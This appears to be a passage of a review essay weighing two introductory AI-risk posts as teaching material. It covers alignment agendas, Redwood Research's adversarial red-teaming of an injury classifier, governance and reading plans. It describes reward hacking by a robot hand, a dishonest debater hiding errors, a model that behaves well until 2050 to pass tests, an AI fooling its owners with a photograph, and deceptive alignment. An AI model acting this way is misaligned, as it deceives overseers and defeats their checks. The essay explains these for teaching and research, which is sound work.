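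The early evidence was encouraging but narrow. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) showed that a model could learn complex behaviour this way without any outside reward. They used algorithmic tasks, which split neatly into parts. A task like planning a career much less clearly does. In a good exercise from the post, readers imagine that they have ten minutes to answer a hard question and can consult three copies of themselves, who can do the same. They then consider whether they could write a novel this way.

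### Debate, assistance games and human feedback

Debate is another way for a person to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. The post warns that training AIs to persuade people could produce persuasive AIs instead of truthful ones.

Theorists call a more precise version of this worry the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that the honest one knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't feasibly find it. In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The honest debater can then win without much more computation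 than its opponent, provided the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Work on the theory continued in October 2026 with *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*.

In assistance games, which Stuart Russell proposed, the AI is unsure what people want and learns from what they do. The post says that this could make an AI willing to be switched off, but leaves out the game theory, which a small example can explain. Suppose an AI estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the AI instead lets the user stop the plan if it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone. An AI that is certain its plan is good has no such reason, even when it is wrong, so the protection weakens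 as the AI becomes surer of what people want.

Learning from human feedback is the plan that companies adopted. The post credits DeepMind with the method's first famous success, a simulated robot that learned to do backflips in 2017, but *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) was joint work by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the robot's reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

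The post also gives the standard warning about a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only looked as if it were holding the ball. Researchers are still looking for ways to stop such tricks. In February 2026, *IR³* proposed splitting the reward that a trained model appears to follow into a legitimate part and a part that comes from exploiting flaws. Developers could then retrain the model on the legitimate part alone, or penalise the other. One version raises the penalty whenever the exploitation passes a set limit. The method depends on splitting the reward correctly, which is hard when nobody has noticed the trick.

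### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The second post says that Redwood Research used adversarial training to reduce injurious story completions from 2.4% to 0.003%. The figures are about right, but adversarial training didn't cause the reduction.

In the experiment, a language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any continuation in which somebody got hurt. For the adversarial training, contractors looked for injurious sentences that the classifier would accept, and the researchers trained it on those. But Redwood Research reported in May 2022 that the classifier had reached 0.003% "with no adversarial training applied", because the researchers had set a very strict threshold, accepting a sentence only when the classifier rated it very likely to be safe. The classifier rejected more than half of all sentences,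 with almost no loss in quality. Human raters preferred the unfiltered sentences about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, gives the raw counts. They tested four classifiers, from the baseline to the most heavily trained, on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Each classifier missed two or three of those, so on ordinary text the best and the worst differed by one snippet.

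Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose:

| Time to find a sentence that fools the classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors with Redwood's editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Twice as long is a real improvement, but it is far from safe if one successful attack can mean a catastrophe. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged this in mid-September 2022, days before the second post came out. The team said it had fallen well short of its aim and regretted the tone of its first report. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot the contractors'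 habits. McDougall and Rudolf may not have seen this follow-up in time, although the May report already gave the credit correctly.

The post explains well why adversarial training might miss the worst failures. An AI might follow the rule "behave well until 2050", and testers who can't convincingly fake the year would never see it misbehave. Redwood has since moved to "AI control", research on how to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned and trying to.

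### Looking inside models and defining terms

On interpretability, the post describes Chris Olah's method of finding the picture that most strongly activates a given neuron in an image model. Some neurons respond to dogs, but others are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. Researchers now often train an extra network to separate these mixed signals, and the Gemma Scope 2 tools that McDougall worked on do this for one of Google's model families. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to produce its answers. They found that when it wrote rhyming verse, it selected the rhyming word before it began the line. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

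The Alignment Research Center wanted to find out what a model knows even when the model has an incentive to hide it. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and could fool its owners by putting a photograph in front of the camera. The AI would know that the diamond was gone, and the problem is to train it to report this. The Center has since worked on mathematical ways of explaining a network's behaviour, and its evaluation team became METR. The post also covers Ajeya Cotra's forecasting method, which compares AI's computing power with the brain's. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete have largely displaced that method.

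MIRI, the oldest organisation in the survey, has changed the most. The post describes it as a group of mathematicians studying how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. By September 2025, when its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI was campaigning for an international halt to superintelligence development. A teacher who uses the post's description of MIRI should present it as history.

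### How balanced the survey is

Larsen's survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, supports the authors' warning about how they divided the second post's space. It listed about two full-time researchers on a programme based on Wentworth's natural abstractions, which has its own section in the post. It also listed about ten people on a truthful AI project that the post doesn't mention.

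The post's unequal coverage matters less than the absence of two subjects that a reader in 2026 would expect: AI control, and the testing of models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Both fit reasonably well into the six classes, but they became prominent only after the post was published.

The second post gives governance a few paragraphs and names one organisation, GovAI. Its questions are how to avoid an arms race and how to make sure developers adopt technical solutions once they exist. These are still good questions, but the post mentions no law, regulator or company policy. This coverage was thin even for 2022. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China about two weeks after the post appeared.

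There is far more to teach by 2026. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks voluntarily by May 2024.

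These rules give the post's technical classes a practical use that was only a hope in 2022. A company that promises extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous needs a reliable test for when that has happened, and a regulator needs a way to check the company's answer. But companies still write their own frameworks and can revise them. A newcomer who learns about governance only from the second post will think of it as a subject for future research, when much of the work is now writing, enforcing and arguing over actual rules.

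## Using the posts as a first reading

People have publicly recommended the first post, but nobody is known to have taught from it. An organiser therefore has to judge it from reading lists, the comments on the post and research on other introductions.

### Who has recommended the posts

In 2022 Jakub Kraus, who ran the Michigan AI Safety Initiative, a student group, asked forum users for the best overviews of AI risk. Kraus's list puts the first post under readings for a popular audience but not under those for AI researchers. AISafety.info, a website of introductory material, includes the post in a later list as one of 35 "short(ish) introductions", but not among the site's six top recommendations.

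Neither list includes the second post. Both include the surveys by Nanda and Larsen, so the compilers may have seen no need for a third.

A post's inclusion on a list is weak evidence that anyone read it. No public syllabus or reading group is known to have assigned either post. No audio version has turned up, though one may exist, since the Nonlinear Library podcast has recorded many posts from both forums. McDougall and Rudolf let anyone repost and share their work if they cite the original, so an organiser can hand out copies.

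### How the first readers reacted

The first post originally opened by calling its main claim bold, given a planet with climate change, over ten thousand nuclear weapons and Vladimir Putin. A commenter objected that this sounded naive about geopolitics and would put off people in government, who are wary of anything resembling propaganda. McDougall and Rudolf replied that the line was a mild joke, meant to acknowledge that people worry about other threats. They said they had asked several people about the opening and had seen no fundamental problem with it, and that they preferred "specific and even provocative-leaning writing". But they accepted that they had misjudged the tone and cut the other threats from the paragraph.

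A later comment, apparently from the same reader, added that mentioning Putin works well with most people but can damage a career in Washington, where someone had once gone blank at the words "Big Data". This is a good reason for organisers to try a text on people from its intended audience. Even after the rewrite, the first sentence ranks AI above every other threat to civilisation this century, though the post never estimates how likely the others are.

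Another commenter found the post acceptable for some readers but "both too technical and not technical enough" for the general public, and far too long. One person replied that a typical college student could follow it and suggested hiding the longer explanations until a reader wants them. Another insisted that it had to be long because an AI disaster is hard to imagine, especially when everyday software is slow, bloated and full of faults. The commenter accepted this but still wanted the introduction to give readers an honest reason to continue.

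The complaint about length is fair. The post is a little over 8,000 words long, and about 2,200 of them come before the three-part case for risk. Much of that opening is the outdated account of AI's abilities.

A different reader argued that the evolution example of inner misalignment is an instance of Goodhart's law, because a taste for sugar was a good guide to calories until technology let people pursue sugar for its own sake. This is partly right, since in both failures a stand-in stops matching the real goal. But Soviet planners could read and rewrite their nail target, whereas nobody wrote down the taste for sugar, and changing what evolution rewards wouldn't remove it from people who already have it. A learner who raises this objection has probably understood both ideas.

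One reader came away more worried about misuse, because an AI that does what its operators want might also obey an order to "destroy X". The post deliberately sets misuse aside, so a session needs other material to cover it. Another reader spotted the slip in the story of the two Earths. It is now corrected in the LessWrong copy but not on the EA Forum, so the LessWrong copy is the better one to assign.

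### What research on other introductions found

No known study has tested either post. The closest evidence on machine learning researchers comes from *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Gates and Burns recruited about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading conferences. These participants went through eight readings and talks in a fixed order, about three and a half hours of material, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

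The researchers tended to prefer technical material by machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* ranked highest, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked lowest. The researchers repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, an emphasis on extinction and a lack of empirical evidence.

The exact ranking is uncertain. The average "liking" scores of the top two were 5.7 and 5.4, and a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time. The researchers could see who had written each piece, and earlier readings may have influenced their view of later ones. The scores also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind about the risk. Another commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, so there was less in them to dispute. Even so, the first post is a poor choice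 for machine learning researchers because it relies on Bostrom's theses and a thought experiment, which gives it more in common with the material at the bottom of the ranking.

In Noah Wilson's pilot study of the general public, 100 Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts. Afterward, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest on concern (1.88) and a piece on literal goals and instrumental convergence scored lowest (1.24), but the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant.

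Wilson treats it as settled that such readings produce a moderate shift in concern, citing an effect size of 0.228. But that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it can't show how much they changed readers' concern. The study had no control group, and 20 of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family. All 100 had just read an alarming text when Wilson asked how it had affected them.

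*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports a more informative result from a live event. It compares the answers of 89 people before and after an hour with Soares, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions.

| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it | Average change |
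|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew little also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 on a five-point scale. This study had no control group either, and the speaker co-wrote it. Another 40 people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

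An hour can evidently change newcomers' opinions, at least for the evening. But a change of opinion is a poor test of a session, because the people whose opinions changed most knew the least about the subject. Anyone who wants to test the posts properly could use the design from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which Severin Field had experts rate the same nine statements before and after reading a randomly chosen passage. One of the passages, a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, served as a control.

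### Choosing readers and readings

The first post best suits patient readers with some university education and no knowledge of machine learning. Researchers in the field can skip the account of training but may still need the definitions. Of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay of about 10,000 words by Nicholas Carlini, is a better text for researchers. Carlini wrote it in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, and addressed it to himself as he was five years earlier, when he wasn't worried about AI.

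Many organisers will want something newer and shorter. One person asked the EA Forum for non-technical readings for politics and philosophy students at Oxford, published in 2024 or later and preferably under 4,000 words. The first post is too old and twice that length. Someone else recommended an online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, saying they could follow it as a pianist who had studied no science since high school.

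Several recent pieces can replace the first post or fill its gaps:

- **For a ten-minute version**, TurnTrout (2025), in *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk*, gives a talk for educated laypeople. The speaker works on alignment at Google DeepMind.
- **For a text with further reading built in**, AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* makes the case in brief and links to longer articles on each step.
- **For misuse and present-day harms**, Adam Jones, in *What risks does AI pose?*, covers discrimination, privacy, bioterrorism and authoritarian rule. There is an audio version.
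- **For the slow route to disaster**, the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* develops an idea close to Christiano's "whimper". It appears in 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*.
- **For disagreement about timing**, the same list includes the researcher Ege Erdil's 2025 case that AGI is probably decades away.

MIRI's own short introduction, *The Problem*, is another candidate. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) calls it "mostly good", but an organiser who uses it should pair it with a less pessimistic text.

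Shortening the second post is easier than replacing it. Its first 650 words or so, through the list of six classes of work, have aged well. Readers who want to know what would help could then read Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk*, which proposes 11 priorities chosen because they help, or at least do little harm, on many different views of the problem. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* is closer in scope to the second post, and warns newcomers that some alignment researchers think other researchers' agendas are hopeless.

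### A one-hour session

The whole first post takes more than 40 minutes to read at 200 words a minute, a sensible pace for unfamiliar material. The six extracts below take 13 minutes, so a group can read them during the session without preparing.

| Extract from the first post | Words (rounded) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The dart in a billion-dimensional space, and the examples of specification gaming | 500 | 2.5 |
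| The definition of aligned AI, and why examples don't teach the right goals | 300 | 1.5 |
| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | 600 | 3 |
| Outer misalignment | 350 | 1.75 |
| CoinRun and deceptive alignment | 350 | 1.75 |
| "Going out with a whimper" | 500 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **2,600** | **13** |

The hour could then run as follows:

1. **0–5 minutes.** Everyone writes down how dangerous they expect AI to be, and why.
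2. **5–12 minutes.** The organiser shows an AI agent doing a real task, then explains training with a one-parameter model. The demonstration replaces the post's list of abilities and most of its argument that AI will pursue goals.
3. **12–25 minutes.** The group reads the extracts.
4. **25–35 minutes.** People guess whether the agent trained on the yellow line went for the yellow gem or the red line, then hear the result.
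5. **35–52 minutes.** Pairs work through the questions below.
6. **52–60 minutes.** Each person names the step they find least convincing, and the organiser gives the best reply to the most popular choice.

The plan leaves out the two Earths because the story tends to start an argument about its numbers. In the last part, somebody may say that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, a view shared by 35% of the experts in Field's survey. The organiser should correct the extract's claim that the two theses make bad goals likely.

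These questions use new cases where possible, so that nobody can answer just by repeating the text.

| Question | A good answer | An answer to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaning robot earns a reward whenever its camera sees no mess, so it learns to face the ceiling. Is this outer or inner misalignment? | Outer. The reward, as written, paid for this. | "Inner, because the robot cheated." |
| An agent has fetched the coin on a million levels. How would you find out what it is really after? | Move the coin. | "Try another million levels." |
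| Why might an AI that knows what we want do something else? | Knowing about a goal is different from having it. | "Because it has become conscious and hates us." |
| Does the orthogonality thesis show that AI will have bad goals? | No, only that a very intelligent AI could have them. | "Yes, because most goals are bad." |
| How could AI lead to disaster if no AI ever deceived anyone? | Institutions could hand their decisions to systems that pursue flawed measures. | "It couldn't." |

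Someone who answers all five well and still thinks the risk is small has understood the post.

### Courses to take next

In 2022, *AI Risk Intro 2* called AGI Safety Fundamentals perhaps the most exciting introductory programme of the previous few years. The programme's technical course had seven weeks of reading and discussion, then a week for a project. A separate curriculum covered governance.

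BlueDot Impact, which took over the programme, has since added shorter courses. By 2025 it offered *The Future of AI*, a two-hour online introduction for people with no background, and longer courses on AGI strategy, technical safety and governance. The two-hour course is the natural next step after a one-hour session. BlueDot also publishes audio versions of its readings. Some participants still finish with a project, such as Wilson's pilot study.

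For people who could already program, the second post recommended two routes into technical work: MLAB (Redwood Research's coding bootcamp) and MLSS (a programme based on public materials and lectures by Dan Hendrycks). The Center for AI Safety still offers lectures and an online course called *Intro to ML Safety*.

McDougall's ARENA built on MLAB's exercises. In 2025 it ran as a full-time course in London for four to five weeks. Participants build and train neural networks, then move on to interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. ARENA publishes its exercises free online, so a local group can work through them. The exercises require confident Python and some university mathematics, so most people who have just finished the first post will need several months of preparation.
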